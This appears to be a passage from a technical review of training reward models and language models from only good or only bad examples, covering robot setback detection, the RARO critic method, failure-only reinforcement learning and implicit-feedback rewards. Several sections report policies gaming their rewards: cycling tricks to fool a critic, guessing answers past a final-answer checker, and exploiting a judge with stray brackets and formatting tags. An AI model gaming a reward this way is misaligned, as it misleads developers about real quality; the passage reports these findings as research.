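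None of the 27 models in the full test tracked setbacks reliably. The smaller RoboReward model lowered its score in only about 4% of the one-second steps in which the task got worse, partly because its five-grade scale is too coarse to register small changes. Robometer lowered its score in 26% of these steps, but only 18% of all its score drops matched real setbacks.

How well the models did depended on the kind of setback:

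- **Drops.** General-purpose vision-language models lowered their scores after a drop much more often than they did at other times.
- **Wrong destinations.** When the robot put an object in the wrong place, the same models lowered their scores hardly more often than usual. Specialised reward models did better, but none caught more than half of these errors.
- **Lost achievements.** When something the robot had achieved later came undone, as with the shelf, most models responded more clearly. Robometer and one version of Robo-Dopamine caught more than half of these losses.

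A drop looks like a setback even to someone who doesn't know the task. Putting a cup on the wrong shelf involves the same grasp, movement and release as putting it on the right one, so the model has to check the cup's final position against the instruction.

Training on real setbacks didn't guarantee better results. VLAC-Cut, whose training included recordings of failures and recoveries, was the best of the specialised models at detecting setbacks overall when given a single camera view, but it detected few lost achievements. Robometer, whose training included reversed videos, did better on these. This is evidence against the idea that any real failure data is enough, but it doesn't show that reversed videos work better than real setbacks, because the two models differ in many other ways.

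A model can miss most setbacks and still sort finished attempts well. The tenth of attempts that RoboReward rated highest contained about twice as many complete successes as a random selection of the same size. Invented failures may therefore be enough for choosing which recordings to keep, even if they are not enough for a reward that guides the robot from moment to moment.

### Which failures can be invented

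The three edits all reuse existing images. Rewinding and cutting can show only states that a robot passes through on the way to success, and changing the instruction can only relabel a success at another task as a failure. The edits can therefore produce a particular failure only if some successful recording already shows it.

Changing a video's instruction is an easy way to produce an example of a robot opening the wrong drawer. RoboReward's errors with wrong objects may come from its choice of examples. Its pipeline illustrates the lowest grade with a robot handling "a completely different object", which is easier to spot than a robot opening a neighbouring drawer. A laboratory could record a robot opening each drawer and pair every video with the instructions for the other drawers.

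Cutting a successful video just before the drawer reaches 54 mm can also produce an example of a drawer that stops at 50 mm. But the clip ends with the gripper still pulling the handle, whereas in a real failure the gripper may have slipped off. A model trained on such clips might learn to rely on the gripper instead of the drawer. Recording some attempts that stop short, with the arm moved away afterwards, would remove this clue.

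Spills, collisions and slips are harder to invent because successful recordings rarely contain them. Editing a recording of a clean pour will not produce nuts on the table. A collision may last a fraction of a second and leave a final scene that looks like success. Simulators can create such events, but the result depends on how well they model friction, weight and contact. According to the survey, a reward model may learn the simulator's artefacts instead of the failure.

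The experiments so far don't show how many real recordings of spills, collisions and slips a reward model needs. To find out, researchers could train the same model on equal numbers of invented and recorded failures, then test it on these events from robots that supplied neither set.

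## What happens when language models learn only from good answers?

Bad text is easy to generate, but the usual first step in teaching a language model to answer questions doesn't use any of it. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect questions with good answers and adjust the model to minimise

−E[log π(a | q)],

where π(a | q) is the probability that the model gives answer a to question q. The model writes one token at a time, so this probability is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

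Raising one answer's probability lowers the others, because the probabilities add up to one. Suppose an answer can continue in three ways. The demonstration uses the first, which has a 40% probability. The second is just as good, the third is wrong, and each has a 30% probability. A training step raises the first one's logit (the score from which the model computes the probability) in proportion to 1 − 0.4, and lowers the other two logits in proportion to 0.3. With a step of size 1, the probabilities become 62%, 19% and 19%, so the wrong continuation loses as much probability as the good one that wasn't demonstrated.

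In a real network the change also spreads to similar questions, so fine-tuning usually makes many bad answers rarer. Which ones become rarer depends on how the network generalises, because the loss doesn't distinguish a bad answer from a good one that nobody wrote down. The model's input also shifts in distribution, because the model continues the demonstrator's text during fine-tuning but its own text in use. Its own text may contain mistakes that no demonstrator made.

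### Learning a reward from the same answers

The model's own answers can serve as a contrast to the good ones, as the agent's attempts do in GAIL. Self-play fine-tuning (Zixiang Chen and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to prefer each demonstration to an answer from its own previous version. Jiaxiang Li and colleagues (2024) learned an explicit reward from fine-tuning data. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) extends the approach to models that reason before they answer.

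Fine-tuning is awkward for models that reason before answering, because demonstrations often contain only the answer. The answer's probability is then a sum over every line of reasoning that could lead to it, which is far too many to add up. A reward that depends only on the answer avoids this sum, because reinforcement learning can try different lines of reasoning and keep those that lead to high-reward answers.

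The loss follows from the reweighting formula for training with a KL penalty, with π₀ as the starting model and r(q, a) as the reward for answer a to question q. The best reward is the one whose trained model makes the demonstrations most probable. Leaving out a constant, this means minimising

L = −E_demonstrations[r(q, a)]/β + E_questions[log Z(q)], where Z(q) = Σ π₀(a′ | q) · exp(r(q, a′)/β).

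To reduce L, the parameters of the reward model move in the direction

E_demonstrations[∇r] − E_model[∇r].

Each step raises the reward of the demonstrations and lowers the reward of the answers the trained model gives. This is maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning with answers in place of paths. Once the model's answers have the same distribution as the demonstrations, the increases and decreases cancel on average and the reward stops changing.

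Cai and colleagues put this into practice with a method called RARO, in which one language model is both the policy and a critic that judges answers:

1. The model writes 16 answers to each question, reasoning before each one.
2. Acting as the critic, the same model compares each answer with the demonstration. Nothing marks which is which. It reasons about the pair, then either picks the one it takes for the demonstration or declares a tie.
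3. The answer earns 1 if the critic mistakes it for the demonstration, 0.6 for a tie and 0 otherwise.
4. The critic earns 1 for finding the demonstration, 0.55 for a tie (0.5 in the poetry task) and 0 otherwise. Half of its training pairs contain current answers and half contain answers from earlier in training.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the model on both sets of rewards.

They tested RARO on three tasks. The first was combining four numbers to make 24, with demonstrations by GPT-5. The second was general mathematics, and the third was writing poems, with about 40,000 published poems as demonstrations. For poetry, the table shows how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the published one. The puzzle model has 1.5 billion parameters and the others have 7 billion.

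| Training | Number puzzle | Mathematics | Poetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with a checker | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

RARO did much better than fine-tuning on the same demonstrations, and on the puzzle it nearly matched training with a program that checks every answer. It took more training steps because the critic has to learn to judge answers first. The mathematics result is also partly due to the set-up, in which the critic is always shown a correct answer, though unlabelled. This makes its task easier than judging an answer on its own.

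### When the answers match the demonstrations

If training succeeds and the model's answers become indistinguishable from the demonstrations, a critic that has to choose between them can only guess. Each answer then earns a reward of 0 or 1 at random, and the policy trains on noise. Cai and colleagues saw this instability in an earlier version, in which the critic judged each answer separately.

Letting the critic declare a tie fixes the problem. A guess earns the critic 0.5 on average and a tie earns 0.55, so the critic does best to declare a tie whenever its chance of guessing right is below 55%. If every pair is a tie, all answers earn 0.6, so the rewards don't favor any change to the policy.

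On the mathematics task with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the full method reached 41.3%. Without ties it reached 38.6%, and with a critic that judged answers separately it reached 36.9%. Each figure has a standard error of about two points, so the apparent benefit of ties alone could be due to chance.

After about 150 training steps, the critic declared a tie around 70% of the time, but the finished model answered only 41% of the test questions correctly. If the training questions were about as hard as the test questions, many of these ties were between a correct answer and a wrong one, and each wrong answer still received a reward of 0.6.

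The policy also learned to exploit the critic. When the researchers trained the critic only on current answers, the policy cycled through a set of tricks, reusing old ones once the critic could no longer detect them. Eventually the critic rated every comparison a tie, and learning stopped. Accuracy was 35.4%, about the same as with supervised fine-tuning.

Even a perfect critic, like a one-class score, does not reward a model for improving on the demonstrations. A model would lose reward for writing better poems than the published ones if the critic could tell the two apart.

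### Training on successes or failures alone

Researchers can use mathematics problems with known answers to measure what correct and wrong attempts each contribute to a model's training. A program compares the model's final answer with the known one and scores the whole attempt +1 or −1. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems, with eight attempts at each. They updated one copy only on correct attempts and another only on wrong ones.

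They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the others scores 50% for every k. A model with a 10% chance of solving each problem scores 10% with one attempt and 81% with 16. Pass@k for a large k therefore falls when a model starts repeating the same approach.

| Training signal | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
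|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Correct attempts only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong attempts only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Both (PPO, a standard method) | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% |
| Both, with wrong attempts weighted ten times as much | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

Training on wrong attempts alone raised single-attempt accuracy on MATH almost as much as training on both, and it did not lower accuracy at 256 attempts. Training on correct attempts alone lowered accuracy at 256 attempts by nearly six points, so the model could no longer solve some problems it had occasionally solved before. The AIME differences at 256 attempts are less reliable, because the contest has only 30 problems and each one changes the score by 3.3 points.

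The gradients explain the pattern. Rewarding a correct attempt raises the logits (the scores before they are converted to probabilities) of its tokens and lowers those of every alternative, including other correct ones, much as supervised fine-tuning does. Penalising a wrong attempt lowers the logits of its tokens and raises those of each alternative in proportion to its current probability. Suppose a wrong continuation has a probability of 50%, a correct one 40% and a meaningless one 10%. After one penalty with a step of size 1, they have about 40%, 50% and 11%. Most of the probability lost by the wrong continuation goes to the correct one, because the model already gave it a high probability.

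Training on failures alone works only if the model's next-best answers are good. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could already solve 96.9% of the MATH problems at least once in 256 attempts, so training had to make its correct answers more frequent rather than find new ones. Zhu and colleagues describe this as refining existing knowledge. They also found that performance declined after hundreds of updates on failures alone, but not when correct attempts kept a small weight.

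*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues more broadly that it is more efficient to specify what to avoid, because errors are discrete and can be listed, whereas good answers vary continuously with context. Arithmetic is a counterexample, since a sum has one correct answer and unlimited wrong ones. The experiment also doesn't show that a model can learn without anyone specifying what is right, because the checker needs the correct answer to every problem to label the failures. Karbasi and colleagues' result for labelled negatives likewise assumes a list that eventually includes every failure.

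### Results on other models

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison on three models with a different set of problems, and the results depended heavily on the model:

- **Qwen2.5-Math-7B.** Either signal alone improved the training reward, but both together improved it more. Training on failures alone matched training on both at 32 attempts but didn't beat it.
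- **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.** This model had already learned to reason from a stronger model's answers, and training on either signal alone made it worse.
- **Qwen3-8B-Base.** With successes alone, the model began to guess answers without working them out. With failures alone, the reward fluctuated without steady progress, and the model eventually produced garbled text.

The garbled text comes from the same gradient. Each penalty moves a little probability to meaningless continuations as well as sensible ones, and without any successes, no update moves it back towards the sensible ones. The length of training may also explain part of the disagreement. Tang and colleagues trained for 300 steps with several updates in each, so they may have reached the decline that Zhu and colleagues reported.

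In both studies, training on successes alone quickly reduced variety, measured as the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, while training on failures alone kept it higher. *EntroPIC* (2025) proves that successes and failures push entropy in opposite directions when rewards are binary and average out to zero. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) uses this effect to control entropy by choosing which attempts contribute to each update. Entropy can hold steady or rise while accuracy improves if the method leaves out better-than-average attempts.

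Both studies also got good results by giving failures more weight than successes. When Tang and colleagues tested different weightings on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, giving successes half the weight of failures worked best. Their own method weights individual tokens, and early in training it gives extra weight to improbable tokens in correct attempts and probable tokens in wrong ones. The method raised the model's average score on five benchmarks from 36.3% to 40.4% and improved the other two models by three to five points.

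*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains only on problems that the starting model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, so that each problem provides both successes to reinforce and failures to penalise. The exact range of success rates mattered little as long as each problem had both.

### What a checker gets wrong

A checker that tests only the final answer gives a lucky guess the same reward as a correct solution. Qwen3-8B-Base probably learned to guess this way when it trained on successes alone, since its correct guesses counted as positive examples and its wrong ones were not penalized.

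The checker also labels whole attempts, so an attempt with nine correct steps and one mistake gets −1 for all ten. When a model makes several attempts at the same problem, some of these wrong penalties cancel out, because the correct steps also appear in successful attempts and get +1 there. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) notes that this doesn't happen when training uses a single attempt per problem. It tests a partial remedy that penalises only the tokens in a failed attempt where the model was least certain what to write next. These tokens are more likely to be real decisions, but the rule doesn't identify which decision caused the failure.

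Hamdan and Yuret found in 2025 that near-misses provide a much stronger training signal than random wrong answers. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites this finding and trains a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning. Developers can also use wrong answers before reinforcement learning begins. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds an optional fine-tuning term that lowers the probability of answers known to be wrong.

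### When users stay silent

No program can check whether a travel plan or a piece of advice is good, but what users do with an answer gives some evidence. Someone who copies it into a document probably liked it, while someone who doesn't may have disliked it or may have been satisfied just to read it. Copied answers are therefore positive examples, and all the others are unlabelled.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, assume that a user copies an answer x only if two things are true: the user likes it, with probability y(x), and is inclined to act, with probability t(x). If these are independent for a given answer, the probability of a copy is y(x) · t(x). An answer without a copy then has the following probability of being one the user liked:

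y(1 − t) / (1 − yt).

Suppose y is 60%. For a factual question, where users often copy good answers, t might be 80%. The formula then gives 23%, so silence is fairly strong evidence of disapproval. In casual conversation, t might be only 5%. The formula then gives 59%, so silence is almost no evidence of disapproval.

ImplicitRM trains one small network to estimate y and another to estimate t, both on top of a fixed language model. In each round, it uses the current estimates to calculate the probability that the user liked each uncopied answer, then trains the first network with these probabilities as labels. It trains the second network in the same way, using the probability that the user was inclined to act.

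Wang and colleagues prove that the loss is unbiased if these probabilities are already correct, but not that training will find the correct ones. As with biased labelling in PU learning, the data determine only the product of the two probabilities. The formulas would also be unchanged if the two networks swapped roles, so the logs alone don't determine which network estimates preference.

The tests simulated the copying on three public datasets of rated answers, with the ratings split into liked and disliked. The table shows R², the share of variation in the true labels that the reward model's predictions explain.

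| Method | HelpSteer (helpfulness) | UltraFeedback (overall quality) | PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every uncopied answer counts as disliked | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| nnPU | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| ImplicitRM without learning t | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Treating silence as disapproval did by far the worst on the first two datasets. When the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the safety rewards, another language model judged 92.6% of its responses to one set of harmful requests to be safe, compared with 83.8% when silence counted as disapproval.

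These results are weaker evidence about real users. The simulated users acted on every liked answer and on half of the disliked ones, which breaks the assumption that liking and acting are independent. The researchers then hid some of the copies at random. As they describe it, the remaining copies were a random sample of the liked answers, which is the simple case that Elkan and Noto's method already covers. Real users are more likely to copy some kinds of good answer than others, and ImplicitRM was meant to correct that bias. The method also assumes that every copy signals approval, so a user who copies an answer to complain about it would count as satisfied.

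### One good answer from a stronger model

A stronger model can supply the missing labels by judging every answer. For 10,000 questions with eight answers each, that takes 80,000 judgements. The policy may also learn to exploit the stronger model's mistakes, as it did with extra brackets and formatting tags in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments.

Kou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models*, reduce this to one call per question. They have in mind organisations that run a small model on their own computers for privacy or cost. The stronger model, called the teacher, answers each question once, and its answer serves as the positive example. The small model first learns to imitate these answers through supervised fine-tuning. It then trains as follows:

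1. It writes several answers of its own, which count as unlabelled because some may be as good as the teacher's.
2. With the teacher's answer in view, it gives each of its own answers a score, and scores the teacher's answer too.
3. For each of its own answers, the method subtracts the teacher's score to get a difference d, and computes the weight exp(d/τ) / (1 + exp(−γd)), where τ and γ control how sharply the weights favour the best answers.
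4. Training shifts the model's probabilities for these answers towards the weights, with a KL penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model.

With τ = 1.2 and γ = 1, three answers that score 0, 1 and 3 points below the teacher's get about 81%, 19% and under 1% of the weight. A good alternative answer therefore keeps some weight instead of counting as a failure. The method takes the idea of unlabelled examples from PU learning, but it doesn't use the PU risk formula or estimate η.

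Kou and colleagues prove that a higher score always leads to a higher weight, and that the weighted average score is close to the best score when τ is small. Both results concern the small model's own scores, which may be wrong. A version that used the scores directly as rewards did worse than fine-tuning alone in six of twelve comparisons.

The full method did better than fine-tuning alone in all twelve cases. The table shows how often a large language model preferred the small model's answer to GPT-4o's, with ties counting as half.

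| Task and small model | Fine-tuning | Scores as rewards | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and probability, Qwen2.5-7B | 53.3% | 55.8% | 57.8% |
| Counting and probability, LLaMA3-8B | 42.7% | 42.2% | 50.8% |
| Geometry, Qwen2.5-7B | 61.3% | 62.8% | 72.4% |
| Geometry, LLaMA3-8B | 45.7% | 45.2% | 63.8% |

These figures measure preferences, even for mathematics, so they don't show how many answers were correct. Imitation alone also accounts for much of the improvement in geometry, where a second round of supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers raised Qwen2.5-7B from 61.3% to 67.8% and LLaMA3-8B from 45.7% to 60.8%. On one writing task, however, the same extra round lowered Qwen2.5-7B from 53.8% to 35.2%, while the full method raised it to 58.8%.
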